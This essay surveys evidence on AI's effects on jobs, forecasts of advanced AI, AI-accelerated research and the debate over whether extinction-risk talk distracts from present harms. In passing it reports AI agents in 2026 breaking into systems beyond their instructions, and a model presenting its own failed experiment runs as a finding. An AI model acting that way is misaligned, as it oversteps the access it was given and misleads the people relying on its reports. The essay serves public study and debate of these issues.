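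Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Almost all of this comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

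The pattern also fits what AI is good at. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, while employment of workers over 40 tended to grow where people use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners know, but is less able to replace what people learn from years of practice.

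They present all this as facts about employment and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Their comparison of otherwise similar occupations shows why. This table gives employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, minus their growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses firms with ADP records going back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

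| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain hardly any of the gap in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates were a poor explanation for the drop, and the gap has kept growing since rates peaked. But adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains could be zero. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so the payroll data can't show whether AI or something else is hurting young graduates. If it is AI, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the adjustment is supposed to isolate.

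There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations were moving apart at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger among ADP's customers, which tend to be big firms, than in national surveys. A summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), adds that results adjusting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the analysis is set up. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain why older workers in the same occupations have been spared, so AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

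### Why national studies find so little

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole workforce and has found no effect from AI. Its original study, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, examined whether the mix of occupations had changed unusually in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should employ a smaller share of workers, but the mix was broadly stable. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

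The Yale and Stanford results can both be right, because a serious change for one age group can be hard to see in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would come to about 1.2% of employment. Employment in the sample grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations over the period.

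The Stanford result is harder to square with *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which directly covers the people most at risk. Using the government's monthly household survey, Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, when AI use at work was at its most widespread. They compared that summer with earlier ones, and new graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but even this higher rate did not rise significantly in 2026.

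One possible explanation is that graduates are finding work in other fields. Someone who wanted to be a junior analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the young workers' losses, leaving their total employment only about 2% lower than in November 2022. These workers might still have lower pay and worse prospects than they expected, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

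There are signs of layoffs in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state's unemployment claims by how exposed each claimant's old occupation is to AI. Claims did not surge statewide up to May 2026. But claims by college-educated workers from exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did claims by exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology. Claims have since eased, with the three-month average for highly exposed occupations falling by 4% or 9% in September, depending on how the researchers measure exposure.

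The Bay Area is a natural place for AI layoffs to start because AI companies and their earliest customers are there. Technology companies also hired most heavily there during the pandemic, so cuts would have been likely even without AI.

### What happened in Danish workplaces

Exposure scores don't show whether a firm uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could tell because Statistics Denmark let them link surveys to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, journalists and teachers. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT arrived.

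Chatbots were widely used. At workplaces that encouraged them, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

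Humlum and Vestergaard found that the number of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were directly replacing beginners, firms that adopted it should have cut back more.

This is strong evidence against blaming the whole decline on chatbots, but they may still have had some effect. About 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used one anyway, so both groups in the comparison include chatbot users. A firm might also stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI later, which would reduce hiring at both kinds of workplace. Finally, the records stop in December 2024, and the effects of assistants that draft emails are a poor guide to the effects of AI agents that can finish whole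 projects by themselves.

AI could also affect pay. In the American payroll data, base pay hasn't moved with exposure. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth in occupations with heavy Claude use was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no effect on employment. Edlich and Slok think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. However, the losses were concentrated among the lowest-paid workers, who had won unusually large raises after the pandemic. Their wage growth was likely to slow anyway, so the result is doubtful as a measure of AI's effect.

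All of these studies cover rich countries, where most exposed workers have local employers. A call centre in Manila or a software firm in Bengaluru often works for clients abroad. A client that replaces the call centre with AI need only let the contract lapse, and the lost jobs won't appear in American payroll or benefit records. The figures from the United States and Denmark are therefore a poor basis for reassuring people in India or the Philippines.

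### The forecasts so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. Unemployment in the United States is now 4.0%, or 6.9 million people out of a labour force of about 172 million. Even a 10% rate would mean about 17 million unemployed. The number of unemployed has been falling over the past year, and it would have to rise by about 250,000 a month from now on to reach 17 million by May 2030.

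That doesn't refute Amodei, who said "could" and whose forecast has more than three years left to run. But a gradual rise should have started to show by now, so his forecast increasingly depends on a sudden one. He has also become less consistent about it. In a January 2026 essay he still expected too few new jobs to replace the old ones. In May, Lichtenberg notes, Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everybody can work on the remaining 10%. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

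The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects a smaller and later effect. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people. He found that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 rather than steadily, and never recovered. In November the bank's economists predicted about one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI had a larger effect.

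The harm from AI job losses would depend on how fast they happened. American employers already lay off around 19 million people a year. If AI displaced 15 million workers over ten years, it would raise that number by about 8%. If most of those losses came within two years, it would raise it by nearly 40%. This would probably happen in a slump, when few employers are hiring and losing a job costs a worker about twice as much as in good times.

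Goldman's idea that employers wait for a downturn is plausible. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep people they don't need, for reasons such as having someone to share the blame when things go wrong or avoiding guilt about cutting jobs. This is one reason he thinks AI will never replace as many workers as its capabilities would allow. But firms can most easily keep unneeded workers when business is good. The weakness of Goldman's forecast is that if the layoffs don't come, people can always say they have been delayed again, so the forecast needs a test it could fail.

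### What divides the experts

Tawil sorts the main views about AI and jobs into three camps and traces their differences to two disputes. One is about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how soon employers will adopt it. The other is about how many new jobs AI will create.

| | The alarmed | The patient | The excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |
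| When AI will do many work tasks reliably | In 5 to 10 years | In more than 10 years | They disagree among themselves |
| Creation of new jobs | Weak | Moderate | Strong, or at least possible |

A person can therefore expect very powerful AI soon without being alarmed. The venture capitalist Andreessen thinks technology always creates more work than it destroys. The economist Autor thinks AI could create good jobs for people in the middle of the labour market if society uses it well, but he calls this a possibility, not a forecast. Tawil puts Brynjolfsson in the same group as Autor, even though people who are alarmed often cite Brynjolfsson's work on young workers.

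People who expect AI to change work slowly point out that factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings. Those excited about AI note that 60% of the jobs people did in 2018 were in occupations that hadn't existed in 1940. Those alarmed by it can cite the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment collapsed after mechanical looms spread. The history of technology supports all three views, so it doesn't show which case AI will resemble.

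Low unemployment is also consistent with all three views. Patient observers expect it because they think change is slow, excited ones because they think new work replaces old, and alarmed ones because most of the job losses they predict are still ahead.

The Danish results are more useful because they show that slow adoption isn't the only reason for the lack of an effect. Most employers in those 11 occupations had taken up chatbots within two years, but workers used the time they saved to do other things. The excited would predict this for tools that help with part of a job. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do the whole job, and one of the patient camp's main pieces of evidence on that is now out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. In March 2026 the best system completed about 4% of them to a professional standard, but in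 November Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2.

The case for patience now depends more on how organisations behave than on what AI can't do. A firm still has to check the AI's work, connect it to old computer systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, but it can remove these obstacles faster if it has a strong reason to. In an experiment with Procter & Gamble, published in March 2025, employees working alone with AI did as well at devising new products as whole teams without it. In November 2026, two large companies outside technology, Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, hinted at AI as a reason for sizeable job cuts. Nobody has shown that the experiment led to Procter & Gamble's cuts. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoff announcements, told Marketplace that until then mostly technology companies had blamed AI.

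### How to tell a delay from no effect

The unemployment rate in 2027 probably won't settle the argument. J.P. Morgan expects it to stay near 4.1%, the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5%, and a survey of professional forecasters falls in between. A rate in that range would be consistent with Goldman's delayed wave of job losses, but also with no wave at all.

A recovery in hiring would give better evidence about what caused the gap. If employers start recruiting again and young people in exposed occupations benefit as much as everyone else, the slow market was probably the cause. If hiring recovers everywhere except in entry-level exposed jobs, interest rates and pandemic hiring become much weaker explanations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the gap using ADP data, so a change should be visible within months.

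Workers who were 23 when the gap opened will be 30 in about 2030. They should have caught up by then if firms only postponed hiring them. But if they never got into these jobs, the gap will move into older age groups as they age, and employers will begin to run short of experienced staff. A gap among workers in their forties that appeared before this group reached that age would be more worrying, because it would mean that AI had begun to replace experience as well.

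Researchers could also repeat the Danish comparison with records from 2026 and later, when firms had agents as well as chatbots. If the firms that use AI most still hire and pay like other firms, people alarmed about jobs will have to explain why. If those firms are cutting staff while their sales grow, the earlier result was due to the weaker tools available then.

The next recession will be the hardest test. A fall in white-collar jobs wouldn't be enough to prove Goldman right, since recessions destroy jobs of every kind. But offices usually suffer less than building sites and factories, so a steeper fall in office jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs would suggest that AI played a part. The recovery matters more. If companies hire back their analysts and support staff within a few years as sales recover, AI was not the main reason for the layoffs. If those jobs don't return with sales,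 as routine jobs didn't after 2001 and 2008, the layoffs that didn't come in 2026 were delayed rather than avoided.

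## How far off the long-term questions are

Some predictions about AI's threats to jobs and to humanity cover the same years, although people often assume the threat to humanity is further off. Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment covers the period up to May 2030, and Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone covers the period up to the end of the decade. A parliament elected for five years in late 2026 would still be sitting on both dates. A 30-year mortgage taken out that year would last until 2056, by which time even much slower forecasts of superintelligence could have come true.

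If both dangers could arrive within a few years, people who agree on the timing can still disagree about what Congress should do first, because the priority depends on how likely each danger is and how bad it would be. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone amounts to about 3.4 million expected American deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to about 340.

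### Tests on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past work bought from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the job needs and the work the professional delivered. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

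An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would pay for it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those rates would equal about six and 95 of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for testing.

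This is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve physical work or dealing with other people, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also counts small projects as much as large ones. Half of all the projects cost $200 or less, so together that half makes up no more than about a sixth of the total value of $144,000. An agent that succeeded mainly on small projects could pass 41% of all projects and earn a much smaller share of the money.

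Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met an average of 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

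The mistakes were not always easy to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. But Epoch had already dropped a simpler charting task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and staff now partly automate it.

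In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer can't rely on a model to judge when its own work is good enough.

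A freelance project comes with a full brief, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing. That may be why Fable 5.2 passes so many freelance projects and none of Epoch's tasks. If so, AI will probably affect freelancers before permanent staff.

Results this uneven make it hard to say when AGI has arrived. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) concludes that the new model is "almost" there. But Mollick notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. People who define AGI differently can give very different dates for it while expecting the same technology.

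### AI that speeds up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on AI learning to do AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains why in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. If recent trends hold, in under a decade AI agents may match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could then squeeze many years of progress into months. People call this recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI would build a better one.

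Between August and October 2026, METR looked for early signs at Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year.

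At twice the old pace, ten years of progress takes five years. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, so the same progress could take between three and a half and nine years. When the team included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, or about seven years.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

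The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a much more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He estimates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

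His extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, but every day researchers need to choose ideas and recognise what matters in a result, and Hong found the models weak at both. In Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell also argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work. Still, a company can speed up research without automating every part of it, and Anthropic seems to have done so already.

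### Forecasts and their record

METR also tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months.

The difference between the two rates has a large effect on dates. Suppose a model can do tasks in December 2026 that take a person one eight-hour day. After eight more doublings, it could do tasks that take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That would happen in August 2031 at the old rate and in April 2029 at the new one. Both dates assume that the trend continues, and the forum post includes a scenario in which it slows down again. METR also counts a task length as within reach if a model succeeds half the time, a success rate few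 employers would accept. The measurements are also becoming less reliable as they matter more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Surveys of experts give later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues, whose survey Jones used for his estimates of existential risk, asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date moved to 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the wording of the question accounts for much of the 69-year gap. The answers are also three years old and predate agents that could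 do much useful work.

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. More recently, experts have tended to move their dates closer. In Grace's survey, the date by which AI was given a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that models failed every task he gave them from his own job, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

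None of these methods is good enough to choose between 2029 and 2047. But advanced AI could plausibly arrive within ten years, and it would be reckless for a government to plan as though that couldn't happen.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such forecasts focus on the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species or a superintelligent being. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

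Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating invention from adoption. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because firms have to reorganise. In slides on the paper, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. On this view, a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is progress in invention, but little evidence of how soon clients will stop hiring freelancers.

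Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that better AI would cause people to lose control. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and supervising AI, much as factory workers went from lifting things to operating machines. They would prefer governments to make society resilient to accidents and misuse rather than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, since that restriction could leave everyone dependent on those companies to avoid mistakes.

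One objection is that adoption is already fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But revenue can grow because a few customers buy much more, and a firm can pay for AI for years before it reorganises anyone's job.

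A more serious difficulty is that AI research hardly needs diffusion. Anthropic uses its models to build the next ones, and it can change its own working methods without waiting for other industries to adopt AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would protect call-centre workers but wouldn't delay a superintelligence that a company developed in its own data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such a system would still need access to the outside world to do much harm. That is true, but everyone's safety would then depend on how well a few companies contain their models.

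It is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they complain that people adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, and say that nobody should change their mind about AI's future because of one product. By the same standard, one impressive model doesn't refute them. They also say that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. Their claim about jobs, that diffusion will be slow, is easier to test. It would be wrong if AI began replacing workers across many industries within a few years of becoming able to do the work.

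### Superintelligence or "distorted intelligence"

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, told Fortune in June 2026 that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". If he is right, AI that could replace most workers may be nearly the same technology as AI that could threaten human control, and the two problems would arrive at about the same time.

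By the autumn Acemoglu was asking whether superintelligence is the right thing to worry about at all. He posted a series of questions on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans replied. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects both sides. Acemoglu argues that people are confusing intelligence with the pursuit of goals. Plants and insects pursue goals without much help, he says, but nobody calls them intelligent. He thinks real intelligence is general and suits its surroundings, whereas AI companies may be training what he calls distorted intelligence, which pursues whatever its training rewards.

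In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions and broke into or interfered with systems they had no permission to touch. Smith (2026) describes one of these, a break-in at Hugging Face, in *Roundup #87*. The incidents show that agents can pursue a task by means their developers never approved, and that developers don't always notice in time. But they aren't evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they could have kept it once people stepped in.

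Acemoglu suspects that the agents were following measures of success that nobody could fully specify. He thinks AI of this kind is "a brittle house of cards" that will be more likely to fail as people demand more of it. He proposes restricting AI to safe areas and handling it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool.

Gans replies, correctly, that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. Safety researchers have long feared a very capable machine that follows a badly chosen goal, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. People may be able to stop a distorted system if it is brittle. But if it becomes highly capable without becoming less distorted, Acemoglu's problem becomes the one safety researchers fear, which he wants people to stop worrying about.

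Gans also opposes the walls, which he says would let only a few people experiment with AI. He thinks societies can deal with AI's faults as they appear, because they have learned to live with people's faults. This works for mistakes that people can recover from, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Unlike a person, an AI could also make thousands of copies of itself to work on the same bad idea.

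The two economists disagree less about who decides what AI is for. Acemoglu asks whose objectives an AI should share, since the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers and of people in poorer countries. Gans agrees that people always choose a model's training objective, and that their choices can carry biases others don't notice. Acemoglu concludes that if AI is even half as important as it is supposed to be, decisions about it need a democratic voice.

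AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, thinks that long-term risks matter but shouldn't be the sole focus. This is sensible on any timeline, since an unfair dismissal in 2026 would still be wrong if superintelligence arrived in 2030. Its complaint that superintelligence gets too much attention is less secure, because an amount of attention that is excessive if the danger is fifty years away may be far too little if it is five.

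### Four combinations of speed

The speed at which AI improves and the speed at which employers adopt it can vary separately. Each combination favours a different framing:

| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth in capabilities** | Both framings, and especially the view that they are one problem: people could lose their jobs and their influence within the same few years | The long-horizon framing: companies could build dangerous systems while most people still had their jobs |
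| **Slow growth in capabilities** | The near-term framing: AI not much better than today's could spread through offices and displace workers without threatening human control | The near-term framing in a milder form: wages, monitoring and bargaining power matter more than mass unemployment, and the case for working on extinction rests mainly on future generations |

Late 2026 looks most like the top right-hand cell. Models are improving very quickly, but employment and pay have so far changed little in most workplaces. If AI research speeds up faster than ordinary employers can reorganise, control over advanced AI could become an urgent problem before mass unemployment does, contrary to the common assumption that job losses will come before superintelligence. Employers could still move the world into the top left-hand cell, for instance by replacing staff with AI during a recession. Governments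 would then have to deal with both problems at once.

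## How each framing directs attention, and whether one crowds out the other

A government can deal with both problems only if it pays attention to both. Any way of looking at a problem makes people overlook something, so someone who sees AI as a threat to human survival may well overlook things that matter to workers. The distraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that talk of extinction leaves society as a whole with less concern for AI's present harms, or less effort to address them.

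### How framing works

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) writes that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning that an audience is more likely to notice and remember them. Framing typically involves defining a problem, naming its causes, passing moral judgement and proposing remedies. In Entman's example, American journalists during the Cold War treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

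Entman thought what a frame leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people, but when the question described it as 400 certain deaths, only 22% chose it.

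Kahneman and Tversky's experiment changed only the wording of the options, but the two framings of AI pick out different facts, and a reader can learn both sets. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how strongly either framing affects people. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced the audience.

His account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to the worry about AI. American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and hardly any suggested negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore gave the idea little coverage, it won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A remedy can disappear from political debate this way without anyone arguing against it. People who want better protection for workers fear that the same will happen to their proposals if politicians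 spend their time debating superintelligence.

### One layoff in both framings

Suppose a company employs 400 people in customer support and replaces 300 of them with AI agents that can answer questions, issue refunds and change customers' account details. Here is how people using each framing might approach it:

| | Near-term framing | Long-horizon framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 300 people have lost their wages | Software now has authority over money and personal data, and other companies will copy this |
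| Causes | Cost-cutting, and staff too weak to bargain over it | Competition to hand decisions to AI before anyone can control it reliably |
| Judgement | Unfair, if the owners keep the savings and the staff bear the losses | Reckless, if nobody can predict or stop what the agents do |
| Remedies | Notice, severance pay, retraining, longer benefits, a say for staff | Testing before use, limits on the agents' powers, a reliable way to shut them down |
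| Questions | What will these people earn next? Did anyone consult them? | Have the agents exceeded their instructions? What will the next model be able to do? |
| Experts | Labour economists, union negotiators, employment lawyers | AI safety researchers, security engineers, forecasters |
| Data | Payroll and benefit records, interviews with staff | The agents' logs, test results, incident reports |
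| Left out | How the agents fail, and what more capable ones might do | The rent, health and careers of 300 people |

Both investigations could be thorough and still miss the customers, or workers abroad whose employer used to handle the company's night calls. They could also miss whether the remaining 100 staff could run the service without the agents, which matters to both. A labour economist might count those 100 as people who kept their jobs, while a safety researcher might count them as human oversight. If they can no longer do the work alone, they have little bargaining power and the company can't easily switch the agents off. Somebody would have to talk to the staff as well as read the logs to find this out.

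The two investigations require mostly different specialists and records, so they needn't interfere with each other. They are more likely to compete for the attention of people who deal with both, such as an editor with room for one story about the company or a legislator with time for one hearing.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews, editorials and blog posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into explicit premises:

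1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

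If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. They note that executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. They cite two examples as evidence that AI companies and politicians attend to present harms. Google withdrew an image generator after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

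They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to make a superintelligence safe.

Their reply about investment is convincing. The one about companies is weaker, because a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still encourage lawmakers to think about distant risks. The example of Newsom's veto is also out of date. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI, the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer, as many of the critics do.

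The reconstruction also makes the argument depend heavily on how the industry behaves. Richards and colleagues argue more simply that people and governments can deal with only so much at once, which doesn't require the "criti-hype" charge that warnings of extinction serve as advertising. But limited attention alone doesn't prove distraction. Concern about extinction would have to draw attention away from AI's other harms, rather than from unrelated subjects such as trade or sport. That attention would also have to be attention that would have helped workers. Whether this happens could differ among the public, legislators, donors and researchers.

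### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on the public in 2024, in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment divided people into four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductory texts on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

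People then rated the different outcomes of AI on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The February experiment used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in May. In June they used all three measures.

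They preregistered 69 hypotheses, which means that they wrote down their predictions before collecting the data. With 69 tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect at all. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report P-values both before and after adjustment for this problem. (A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect.)

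This table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings of AI's immediate harms:

| Measure | Experiment | Change in rating | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
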